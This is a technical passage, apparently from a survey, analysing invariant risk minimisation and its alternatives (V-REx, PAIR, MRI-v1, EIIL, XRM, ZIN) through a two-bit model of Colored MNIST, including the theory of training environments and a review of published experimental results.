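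In the two-bit model the reasoning is exactly right, because the loss of any fixed predictor changes linearly with β. The loss at β = 0.9, for example, is 14 times the loss at 0.25 minus 13 times the loss at 0.2, so one can calculate it without any data from β = 0.9. Another version of the method, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted sum of this kind, allowing negative weights up to a chosen limit.

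To see what equal losses require, collect the terms of the loss that contain b. For a predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2, they add up to

w2·(a·w1 − 1)·b

The loss is the same at two values of β only if w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/a. The bad scalar IRM solutions have w1 = 1/(2a) and a nonzero w2, so their losses differ. Some predictors that use X2 do have equal losses, but those losses are higher than the stable predictor's. Once the terms in b vanish, the loss is ½·(1 + w1² + w2² − 2a·w1), which is smallest at the stable predictor, w1 = a and w2 = 0. So in the two-bit model, requiring equal losses is enough without any invariance condition. The same argument works for predictors that are not odd.

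Requiring a predictor to have the same loss in every environment can even correct a mistake made by full IRM. Kamath and colleagues constructed a different family of environments, in which two inputs, X1 and X2, each take the values −1, 0 and +1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, so both are invariant predictors. The environments differ in how often X2 is 0. The loss of 0.3·X1 is always 0.47, but that of 0.3·X2 ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5. If X2 is rarely 0 in training, IRM selects 0.3·X2, whose worst-case loss is no better than that of always predicting 0. A strict equal-loss condition would rule out 0.3·X2 and allow 0.3·X1.

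However, a penalty is weaker than a strict condition. In the α = 0.1 example, the bad predictor's training losses differ by only 0.0165, so their variance is about 0.00007, and the V-REx weight has to exceed 600 before the stable predictor scores better. Halving the gap between the training values of β divides the variance by four. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, modify the penalty slightly and derive a scheme for tuning its weight.

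### Pareto IRM

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies the equal-risk penalty to Kamath and colleagues' counterexample. It describes IRMv1's failure there in terms of multi-objective optimisation, where a solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The training environments are (0.1, 0.11) and (0.1, 0.4). In these environments, the bad scalar IRM solution has a lower average loss than the stable predictor, and both have a scalar IRM penalty of zero. The stable predictor is therefore not Pareto optimal, and no choice of λ can make it the minimum of the IRMv1 objective.

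Adding the variance of the losses as a third objective changes this, because the stable predictor does better on that objective. Chen and colleagues prove that, among odd predictors, only the zero predictor and the stable predictor satisfy both the scalar IRM condition and the equal-loss condition. They note that without the restriction to odd predictors, a circle of predictors satisfies both. Under the square loss, minimising training loss over this circle still gives the stable predictor.

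The proof doesn't show how to balance the three objectives in practice. Fixed weights can't reach every Pareto optimal solution, so the method, PAIR, first trains with ERM and then adjusts the weights during training to match preferences set in advance. The default preferences are 1 for the average loss, 10¹⁰ for the scalar IRM penalty and 10¹² for the variance.

Chen and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST with the α = 0.1 settings:

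| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 83.7% |

With fixed weights, combining the penalties did no better than V-REx alone, and PAIR's lead over V-REx is smaller than the reported spread between runs. The accuracies also don't measure the failure in the theory, because in the exact model ERM, scalar IRM and the stable predictor all reach 90% accuracy here and differ only in their losses. ERM's 73.3% must therefore come from something the exact model leaves out, such as a network that recognises colours more easily than digits.

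V-REx alone solves the two-bit problem, but PAIR also keeps the scalar IRM penalty. Chen and colleagues justify this with another Colored MNIST experiment, in which they made the two training environments more and more alike. V-REx's performance fell more sharply than IRMv1's. Chen and colleagues explain that the variance of the losses vanishes as the environments converge, while the scalar IRM penalty still provides a signal. The two-bit model only partly supports this explanation. A badly scaled predictor does incur the scalar IRM penalty even in identical environments, but ERM's predictor is already well scaled for the pooled data. When training starts from ERM's predictor, both penalties shrink with the square of the gap in β.

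### A linear alternative

Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), trace the counterexample to the average of f² in the scalar IRM condition. The condition sets the average of f·Y equal to the average of f² within each environment, but the average of f² changes between environments, so the condition does not force the averages of f·Y to match across them.

Huh and Baidya's method, MRI-v1, directly requires the average of f·Y to match across environments. In the two-bit model this average is w1·a + w2·b, so a match at two different values of β forces w2 to be 0. Because the requirement is linear in the weights, it has no spurious solutions like those of scalar IRM, and minimising the loss then gives the stable predictor. In a similar problem with one stable and one spurious feature, Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points. IRMv1 mostly ended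 at a wrong solution, whereas MRI-v1 always reached the right one.

### The cost: environments that differ in noise

All these repairs depend on a property of the two-bit model that real data may lack, namely that the stable predictor is equally accurate everywhere. The first example in the IRM paper doesn't have this property. Arjovsky and colleagues define three continuous variables:

X1 = Gaussian noise with variance σ²
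Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

In the two training environments, σ² is 10 and 20. The relation between X1 and the average of Y is the same in both, so X1 is the stable feature and the predictor f = X1 is invariant. But Y is noisier around X1 in the second environment, so the square loss of f is 5 in the first and 10 in the second, and f fails a condition that requires equal loss across environments.

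What the condition accepts is worse. The loss of a predictor w1·X1 + w2·X2 is

½·( σ²·[(1 − w1 − w2)² + (1 − w2)²] + w2² )

This loss is the same for both values of σ² only if the square bracket is zero, which requires w2 = 1 and w1 = 0. The only linear predictor with equal losses is therefore the shortcut, X2. Its loss is only ½ in both training environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues also allow a test environment where X2 is fixed at a million, and the shortcut fails completely there.

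Scalar IRM gets this example right. Its condition becomes

σ²·[(w1 + w2)·(1 − w1 − w2) + w2·(1 − w2)] = w2²

For this to hold at both values of σ², each side must be zero. This gives w2 = 0 and w1 equal to 0 or 1, and w1 = 1 has the lower loss. MRI-v1 also fails, though less badly. The average of f·Y is σ²·(w1 + 2·w2), which is the same in both environments only if w1 = −2·w2, and the best predictor of that form is 0. Huh and Baidya assume that the label has the same distribution in every environment, but in this example its distribution varies.

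The strict version of each condition, applied to linear predictors, selects the following:

| Condition | Two-bit model, α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and 0.25 | Gaussian example, σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar IRM | 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 | X1 |
| Equal losses | 0.8·X1 | X2 |
| Equal averages of f·Y (MRI-v1) | 0.8·X1 | 0 |
| Scalar IRM and equal losses | 0.8·X1 | No predictor qualifies |

In the Gaussian example, no linear predictor satisfies both scalar IRM and equal losses. A method that combines the two conditions therefore has to trade one off against the other, and what it learns depends on how heavily it weights each penalty.

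Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their proofs that equal losses recover the causal relation assume that the label is equally predictable at every input, and V-REx did poorly on simulated tasks from the IRM paper in which the noise differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had used the Gaussian example to make a similar criticism of an older method, invariant causal prediction, which looks for variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. In that example, the distribution of the stable predictor's errors varies between environments.

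The two-bit model can't represent this problem, because changing the noise in X1 means changing α. That also changes the average label given X1, so the relation is no longer stable even by IRM's definition. A slightly richer classification problem can represent it. Suppose X1 is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 75% on hard ones, and a predictor can tell which is which. The best predictions from X1 then have a square loss of 0.095 on easy cases and 0.375 on hard ones. If 20% of cases are hard in one hospital and 60% in another, the overall losses are 0.151 and 0.263, even though the relation between the features and the label is the same in both. An equal-risk penalty penalizes this difference, and one way to reduce the difference is to make worse predictions on the easy cases.

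## Theory: which environments are needed, and who labels them

All the alternatives to ordinary training (ERM) described so far compare training environments. With only one environment, every representation is trivially invariant, and IRM reduces to ERM. How many environments a learner needs, and how different they must be, depends on the problem. The learner must also know which environment each example came from, and many datasets lack this information.

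### Why two values of β are enough

In the two-bit model, two environments are enough as long as their values of β differ. Kamath and colleagues prove this for both full and scalar IRM. Each of the eight probabilities in an environment contains β only once, either as β or as 1 − β. The slope G that scalar IRM checks is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so for any fixed predictor f it has the form

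G(f, β) = A(f) + β·B(f)

where A and B do not depend on β. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Passing the check at two values of β therefore means passing at all of them, as with the odd solutions under the square loss. The argument also covers lopsided predictors and the logistic loss.

The average label in a group of inputs either does not depend on β or differs between any two values of β. Full IRM therefore rules out the same groups with two environments that have different values of β as it would with any larger number.

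Other problems can need more environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes a simulation with two features and 200 examples per environment. Across the first two environments, both the first feature alone and the pair were invariant. A third environment was needed to select the first feature alone over the pair.

### When the stable feature changes outside the training data

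The argument for two environments assumes that α is the same everywhere. Kamath and colleagues also describe a family of two-bit environments in which α is constant only in training. A number θ between 0 and 1 determines the environment:

for θ up to 1/4: α = 0.1 and β = 1.2θ
for θ above 1/4: α = (6θ − 1)/5 and β = 0.3

Both lines give (0.1, 0.3) at θ = 1/4, so the environments change continuously with θ. Suppose the learner has unlimited data from every θ below 1/4, which is infinitely many environments. The predictor 0.8·X1 is invariant across all of them, and IRM selects it. Above 1/4, β stops changing and α climbs towards 1, which the learner cannot infer from its training data. X1 then almost always disagrees with the label, so the error rate of 0.8·X1 approaches 100% and its square loss approaches 1.62, compared with 0.5 for the zero predictor.

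Kamath and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the probabilities to be analytic functions of θ. Analytic functions, such as polynomials and exponentials, can be written as a power series around every point, so they cannot stay constant over an interval and then change. Kamath and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any choice of two or more training environments gives full IRM the same invariant predictors as the whole family would. The exceptions are coincidences. For instance, if β were θ(1 − θ), then θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7 would both give β = 0.21, and comparing those two environments would reveal nothing.

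The proof works because the number of possible groups of inputs is finite. If a group's average label changes with θ, the probability that it is the same in two randomly chosen environments is zero, so the probability that this happens for at least one of finitely many such groups is also zero. Scalar IRM has infinitely many candidate predictors, so the corresponding proof requires a range of training environments (strictly, a set of positive measure). The proof for full IRM also requires such a range when there are infinitely many possible inputs, and Kamath and colleagues do not know whether a finite number of environments could be enough.

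This condition is hard to rely on in practice. Polynomials are analytic, and a polynomial can approximate the family above as closely as one likes. If a polynomial's α is always within 0.0001 of the original, almost any two training environments would show that X1 is not exactly stable, but only through a difference in α of at most 0.0002. Detecting a difference that small would take about 18 million examples from each environment.

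### More than one invariant predictor

Even if the training environments identify the invariant predictors correctly, IRM can choose the wrong one. This is what happens in Kamath and colleagues' three-valued example, where IRM may prefer 0.3·X2 to 0.3·X1. X1 is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and is otherwise equally likely to be −1 or +1, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The average label given both inputs is

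E[Y | X1, X2] = 0.3·(X1 + X2) + g

The correction g depends on θ and on both inputs, but it averages to zero given either input alone. When both inputs are +1, for example, the average label is about 0.66 at θ = −0.1 and 0.31 at θ = 0.3. No single predictor that uses both inputs is therefore optimal at every θ, so an IRM predictor has to use one input or the other. Kamath and colleagues checked all 511 groups of the nine possible input pairs by computer. Only six groups had a nonzero average label that was the same at every θ, and each of these is defined by X1 alone or X2 alone.

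An input of 0 gives no information about the label, so 0.3·X2 does better when X2 is rarely 0. Its square loss is 0.47 + 0.09θ, compared with a constant 0.47 for 0.3·X1, so IRM selects 0.3·X2 if θ is negative in every training environment. A stricter test of the relation between X2 and the label would not rule out X2, because the whole distribution of the label given X2 is the same in every environment and only the frequency of each value of X2 changes. Kamath and colleagues point out that we could require the joint distribution of label and representation to be constant. This would select X1, but no representation can satisfy the requirement if label frequencies differ between environments.

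*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which several environments identify a single set of stable predictors in a regression model. Leaving out a stable predictor must break invariance, and adding a spurious one must make the relation vary between environments. Spurious predictors must also never compensate exactly for a missing stable one. In the three-valued example, X2 can substitute for X1 in much the way the last condition forbids.

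### Exact invariance and finite samples

These results assume that the learner knows each environment's distribution exactly. In the sampling example from the previous section, Kamath and colleagues replaced (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3) with (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Errors of this size are typical with several thousand examples per environment. The best multiples of X1 are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single multiple passes the scalar IRM check in all three environments. Adding X2 or allowing lopsided predictors does not help. Only the zero predictor passes, so scalar IRM discards a feature that is right about 75% of the time because its accuracy appears to vary by one percentage point.

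The obvious solution is to allow some slack. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed a version of scalar IRM that accepts any predictor whose average squared slope is at most ε. They found that the amount of data it needs, compared with ERM, depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, the average label given the whole input is the same in every environment, and only the frequency of the inputs changes. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor, and for large classes of models they need nearly the same amount of data. The two-bit model exhibits covariate shift when α is 0.

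The other kind includes features that the label causes and features that share a hidden cause with it. Here ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM with slack gets within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal predictor, using a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². By this bound, halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. This is an upper bound, so IRM may need less.

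### Variety matters more than number

A learner also needs more data when the gap between environments is smaller. Suppose we want to detect that the correlation between X2 and the label differs between two environments. If β is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other, 100 examples from each put the expected difference at two standard errors. If β is 0.14 and 0.16, the gap is one fifth the size, and the same test takes about 2,500 examples from each, 25 times as many.

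Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, found the same kind of scaling in a linear model with many features. They use γ to measure how differently the environments shift the spurious features. When the label drives these shifts, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ². If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

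A large gap isn't always enough, because the environments must also differ in the right ways. Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires environments that vary in enough directions, and about twice as many environments as input dimensions. Two-bit environments with the same α vary only in β, so they fail the first requirement no matter how many there are. This is how the bad scalar IRM solution at α = 0.1, 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2, remains a solution however many of these environments are added. A different kind of environment would eliminate it, such as one in which X2 is a noisy copy of X1 instead of the label. X1 would still be stable there, but the bad solution would fail the check.

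With many features, finding the stable ones may also take too long. Full IRM has to check 15 groups in the two-bit model and 511 in the three-valued example, and the number doubles with each additional possible input. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which exhaustive search needs only a moderate number of examples to find the stable direction, but no fast algorithm can find it. This worst-case result assumes that a related search problem is hard, which has not been proven.

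### Pooled data do not identify the stable feature

So far, the learner has known which environment each example came from. If somebody pools the data and discards the labels of the environments, this information can be impossible to recover. Compare two sources of data, each an equal mixture of two environments:

| Environment | Both right | Only X1 right | Only X2 right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
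| (0.25, 0.1) | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| (0.25, 0.2) | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| (0.2, 0.15) | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| (0.3, 0.15) | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The first source is the original Colored MNIST setting, in which X1 is stable. In the second source, X2 is stable and the error rate of X1 varies. When the environments within each source are pooled, the two sources have the same distribution. With environment labels, full IRM selects 0.5·X1 for the first source and 0.7·X2 for the second. Without the labels, any algorithm must treat both sources alike, so it cannot make the right choice in both.

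This example comes from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which also proves a general version. For pooled data with spurious features, another process always exists that generates the same data but in which at least one of those features counts as stable. A learner therefore needs either further information or an assumption about what shortcuts look like, and more pooled data can't replace these. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) makes the related point that, in regression, fitting one model to the pooled data doesn't remove the bias from spurious features.

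### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Some methods nevertheless try to reconstruct the environments. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) starts with a reference model, usually one trained by ERM. It keeps this model fixed and divides the training examples into two environments to maximize the model's IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model on these environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

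In the two-bit model, the division with the largest penalty separates the examples that the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. On the pooled Colored MNIST data, ERM's decisions follow X2, so one inferred environment contains the examples where X2 equals the label and the other contains the rest. Because the errors of X1 and X2 are independent, X1 is still wrong 25% of the time in both. The inferred environments are therefore (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 1). They differ far more than the real environments do, and IRM selects 0.5·X1. This agrees with Creager and colleagues' finding that inferred environments gave better results on Colored MNIST than the original ones.

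All of this assumes that the reference model relies on the shortcut. If the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), ERM's decisions follow X1, and the same procedure produces the environments (0, 0.225) and (1, 0.225), which make X1 look like the unstable feature. IRM then selects 0.55·X2, which is wrong 90% of the time at β = 0.9, whereas ERM would have been wrong 10% of the time. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to a reference model that uses only the spurious feature, though they found that a model using a mixture of features could still be good enough.

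Lin and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They built a second version of Colored MNIST, called MCOLOR, in which colour is stable and digit shape is spurious, with the same pooled statistics as the original. They also tested learning from failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. The test accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
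|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both datasets. EIIL learned to rely on digit shape each time, which is why it succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other.

Creager and colleagues also report a gain on Waterbirds, a less artificial set of bird images in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. EIIL improved accuracy on the worst group of images by 18% over ERM. But such gains may depend on some group labels, because researchers often use a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training the reference model. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, compiled results with and without such a set. With it, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds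 was 78.7%, against 72.6% for ERM. Without it, EIIL's accuracy fell to 64.5%, below ERM's 70.4%.

### Removing the need for a labelled validation set

Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimisation (XRM) to avoid this dependence. It splits the training data at random and trains one network on each half. If a network confidently misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM may replace that example's label with the wrong prediction. With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. As training continues, more labels agree with the shortcut, and both networks rely on it more. XRM then puts an example in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right. It chooses the training settings that produce the most replaced labels.

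Other methods can then use the new labels. Pezeshki and colleagues mainly used group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Across four standard datasets of images and text, its worst-group accuracy averaged 68.5% without environment labels, 79.4% with XRM's labels and 81.4% with human ones. (These averages come from the paper's results for each dataset, but its text gives 80.4% for XRM.) BAM, another method that uses no environment labels, did slightly better than XRM, with an average of 79.8%.

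On Colored MNIST, group DRO reached 69.5% accuracy with XRM's environment labels but only 10.2% with the original ones. The two-bit model explains the difference. X2 is more reliable than X1 in both original environments, so even the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss across them follows X2, and that predictor is right only 10% of the time when the correlation reverses. If XRM's networks follow X2, its environments are (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 1), and the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss is 0.5·X1.

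XRM assumes that the shortcut is the feature a network learns fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, where networks pick up colour faster than shape. The average test accuracies were:

| Stable feature | Pooled accuracy of shape and colour | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% and 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% and 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
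| Shape | 85% and 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% and 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, and so do the last two. In each pair, XRM beats ERM by at least 15 points when shape is stable and trails it by at least 28 points when colour is stable. Someone with only the training data could not tell which method to use. Pezeshki and colleagues recommend XRM when the user wants to ignore the fastest-learned feature. The user has to make that judgement about the task, because XRM does not determine it.

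### Using other information about each example

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, needs an additional variable for each example, such as the time or place of collection. Using only this variable, it learns to divide the data into environments so that the current representation looks as unstable as possible. ZIN measures instability by how much the loss falls when each environment gets its own classifier. At the same time, it trains the representation to keep both this fall and the overall loss small.

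Suppose the earlier half of the pooled two-bit data came from one environment and the later half from the other. Dividing the data by date would recover the original environments, whether X1 or X2 was the stable feature. EIIL cannot do this because it chooses the division from the inputs and labels, which are the same whichever feature is stable. A date isn't always enough, since the variable used to divide the data must reveal how the spurious feature changes without making the stable one appear to change. Lin and colleagues derive conditions on this variable that are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. In their experiments, ZIN did better than EIIL and about as well as IRM with the true environment labels.

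An inferred division into environments is also hard to check. Pezeshki and colleagues say that the environment should give no further information about the label once we know the stable feature. Testing this requires knowing the stable feature, which the learner is still trying to find.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this problem with a check that requires at least one individual input feature to carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the constructed environment. All the paper's environments passed, the weakest with 0.396 nats. The check may suit covariate shift, but it would reject the true environments of the two-bit model, because X1 and X2 are each +1 half the time in every environment and so neither carries any information about the environment.

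Zhou and colleagues suggest a diagnostic that fits correlation shift better, based on how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. In the original Colored MNIST environments, the correlation's range is 0 for X1 and 0.2 for X2, which correctly identifies X2 as the shortcut. In EIIL's division of the same data, the range is 0 for X1 and 2 for X2. The result would be the same if X2 were the stable feature, so the larger range isn't stronger evidence against X2.

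## Experiments on Colored MNIST

The theory so far assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a learner that receives the digit's class and its colour as two clean bits. Colored MNIST removes these assumptions but still lets the researcher set α and β, so it is the most direct test of whether the two-bit results describe trained networks. The results describe ordinary training (ERM) fairly well and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) less well. The best-known scores for IRM also depend on settings that its inventors chose based on test performance.

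### The construction

Arjovsky and colleagues gave each MNIST image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then copied the final label into a colour variable and flipped the copy with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. They coloured the image red if the colour variable was 1 and green if it was 0.

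Each image's colour is based on its final label, after some labels have been flipped, so the errors of shape and colour are independent given the label, as in the two-bit model. The model draws the label first, while the dataset starts from the image, but Kamath and colleagues note that the two orders are equivalent. The standard version has 25,000 images in each training environment and 10,000 in the test environment. The network is small and fully connected, and its input is a 14 × 14 pixel image with a red and a green channel.

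### The 2019 results and the two-bit predictions

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times. The table sets their average accuracies beside the two-bit predictions:

| Model | Training | Test | Predicted training | Predicted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 85% | 10% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% | 75% | 75% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 75% | 75% |

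The grayscale model shows how accurately this kind of network can predict the label from shape alone. A network that misreads a fraction m of the digits has an expected accuracy of 0.75 − 0.5m, because misreading a digit whose label was flipped counts as correct. The test accuracy of 73.0% therefore corresponds to misreading about 4% of digits.

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most any rule can achieve on new images from the two training environments, so the network must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy is 17.1% rather than the predicted 10%, so it doesn't always follow the colour. Following the digit in about 11% of the images where digit and colour conflict would give this accuracy. The two-bit ERM predictor never follows the digit in such cases, because its four possible inputs don't distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones.

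IRM's training accuracy is 3.9 points above its test accuracy, compared with 0.5 points for the grayscale model, so it still makes some use of colour. If the network reads digits perfectly, each percentage point of the images with conflicting digit and colour that it decides by colour raises its training accuracy by 0.1 points and lowers its test accuracy by 0.65 points. Deciding about 5% of these images by colour would therefore produce a gap of this size, but it would be hard to notice during training because it would raise training accuracy by only about 0.5 points. The rest of IRM's shortfall in accuracy suggests that its network misreads about 10% of digits, more than twice as many as the grayscale model.

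Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output, with one curve per environment. The curves would coincide for a perfectly invariant predictor. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that a lack of data caused this separation, since few images produce extreme outputs and the training environments differ little there.

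### A gradual change instead of a threshold

In the two-bit model, ERM's decisions switch from colour to digit as soon as the average training β exceeds α. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained networks on several versions of the dataset and always tested at β = 0.9. Their ERM scores change gradually:

| Label noise | Training β | Two-bit ERM | ERM | IRMv1 |
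|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 and 0.2 | 10% | 19.6% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 0.1 and 0.3 | 10% | 28.5% | 70.1% |
| 25% | 0.35 and 0.45 | 75% | 61.6% | 71.6% |
| None | 0.1 and 0.2 | 100% | 92.7% | 91.0% |

In the third row, colour is the less reliable feature, yet it still lowers ERM's accuracy by 10 points compared with a grayscale model, which scored 71.6%. One likely reason is that ERM relies on colour when the digit is unclear. IRMv1 eliminated this loss.

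In the last row the digit determines the label, so the two-bit model predicts that ERM will ignore colour. Colour still reduced the network's accuracy by about 5 points, compared with the grayscale model's 97.9%. IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, even with 20 times the usual number of training steps. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference between the environments was too small for IRMv1 to exploit when the digit was so reliable. The exact theory gives a simpler reason to expect no gain, which is that without label noise the stable predictor already has the lowest training loss, so the IRM penalty isn't needed to favour it.

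### Testing the predicted failure

The theory also predicts that scalar IRM does worse than ERM when α is 0.1 and the training values of β are 0.2 and 0.25. Kamath and colleagues tested this with the 2019 network. They ran 100 repetitions with the square loss, each with a new split of the training data and new hyperparameters drawn at random from the ranges that Arjovsky and colleagues had searched. For example, the hidden layers had between 64 and 511 units. In the IRMv1 runs, λ stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then jumped to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. Because the hyperparameters are random, the results show how a typical run behaves, and neither method is tuned better than the other.

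On the original problem, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though it did not quite match the best invariant predictor. In the failure case, the two methods had about the same test loss, whereas the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM.

Kamath and colleagues then tried a network closer to the two-bit model. One branch reduces the grayscale image to a single number, another assigns a number to each colour, and a small layer combines the two. IRMv1's disadvantage was easier to see in this network. They also swapped the roles of the features, making colour stable and digit shape spurious. The two versions are equivalent in the two-bit model, but the networks behaved differently on them. The disadvantage was clearest in the two-branch network when colour was stable. With the logistic loss, it was generally harder to see, though again clearer when colour was stable.

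Part of the explanation may be that a network reads colour without error. When colour is the stable feature, X1 has exactly the noise that the theory specifies. When the digit is the stable feature, misread digits add noise. If a network misreads 6% of digits, X1 is effectively wrong in about 15% of images instead of 10%, and the extra odd solutions that cause the failure no longer exist at that noise level.

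The predicted effect is also small. At β = 0.9, the exact losses of ERM and scalar IRM differ by 0.08 in the failure case, compared with 0.61 in the original problem. For each method, Kamath and colleagues picked the failure-case run with the best training objective. Its test loss was about 0.5, no better than always outputting 0. Imperfect training therefore raised the test loss more than the choice of objective did.

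Kamath and colleagues conclude that trained networks essentially reproduce the failure. This is accurate for the split network with stable colour but somewhat overstated for the original network. The theory correctly predicted that IRMv1 would lose its advantage at α = 0.1, but its ranking of the two methods didn't hold for the original network, even on images made to match the model.

### Choosing settings with test data

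IRM's 66.9% accuracy depends on using test accuracy to select the network, which would not be possible if the test environment were unknown. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily, but for IRMv1 they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes another invariance method, reports that the search had 50 trials and that the selected network had 390 hidden units and a λ of about 91,257.

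Selecting on validation images from the training environments would have chosen a different network. On these images, predicting from colour is 85% accurate and predicting from the digit is 75% accurate, so the usual rule of keeping the model with the best validation accuracy favours the shortcut. Selecting by the training objective doesn't solve the problem either. When Kamath and colleagues selected an IRMv1 network this way on the original problem, its test loss was notably higher than that of a predictor that always outputs 0.

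A more recent comparison shows how much results can depend on model selection. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) selected models using validation data from the training environments. At β = 0.9, IRM scored 10.0% and ERM 10.3%, about what a rule that copies the colour would score. The networks and training procedures may also have differed from those used in 2019, so model selection may not explain all of IRM's drop from 66.9%.

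An independent replication, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, suggests that few settings work. Its author got above 60% test accuracy only after trying many settings, and the results varied with the random seed. When λ was too high, the network became the zero predictor from the theory, giving the same output for every image and staying at 50% accuracy. When λ was too low, the network behaved like ERM and scored about 10% at test. Starting with no penalty and raising it slowly helped most. The author stopped training once accuracy was acceptable in every environment, including the test environment, and acknowledged that this was bad practice.

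Chen and colleagues found that IRMv1 needed exhaustive tuning of its penalty weight λ and of the initial ERM phase to perform best on a modified Colored MNIST. Huh and Baidya attribute part of this difficulty to the penalty, whose weight has to grow during training to approximate a strict condition. This makes training slow and unstable. They recommend the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a second term that accumulates the remaining violations of the condition. This method works with penalty weights of around 10.

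These practices were still in use in 2025. *DivIL* (2025) kept the winning settings from the 2019 search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) chose the range of settings for every method by looking at test performance, and describes this as hard to avoid on Colored MNIST. Tuning every method this way removes the advantage IRMv1 had over ERM in 2019, but the resulting scores are still little evidence of how well a method would perform in an unseen environment.

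*GRIT* (2025) describes a cleaner protocol. It sets aside 10,000 digits for validation and colours them with β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while the test environment stays at 0.9. Copying the colour scores 90%, 80% and 70% on the three validation environments, while reading the digit perfectly scores 75% on each. Copying the colour has the higher average, 80% to 75%, but reading the digit has the higher minimum, 75% to 70%. Selecting the model with the highest minimum can therefore find the stable predictor without data from a reversed environment, provided that one validation environment has a β above α.

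Someone with labelled data from the reversed environment may not need IRM, since adding these data to the training set can raise the average β above the label noise. The scores in *Feature Matching Intervention* are consistent with this. ERM reached 71.6% when the test environment had a β of 0.1, and 72.9% when it had a β of 0.2. In such comparisons, training usually covers all the other environments, which here would include the reversed one.

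### Varying the environments

Choe and colleagues changed the environments one property at a time. They used 256 hidden units and a λ of 10,000 after the first 100 steps throughout, rather than the best-performing settings from 2019. IRMv1 still reached 67.6% accuracy on the original problem, so its success does not depend on one exact combination of settings.

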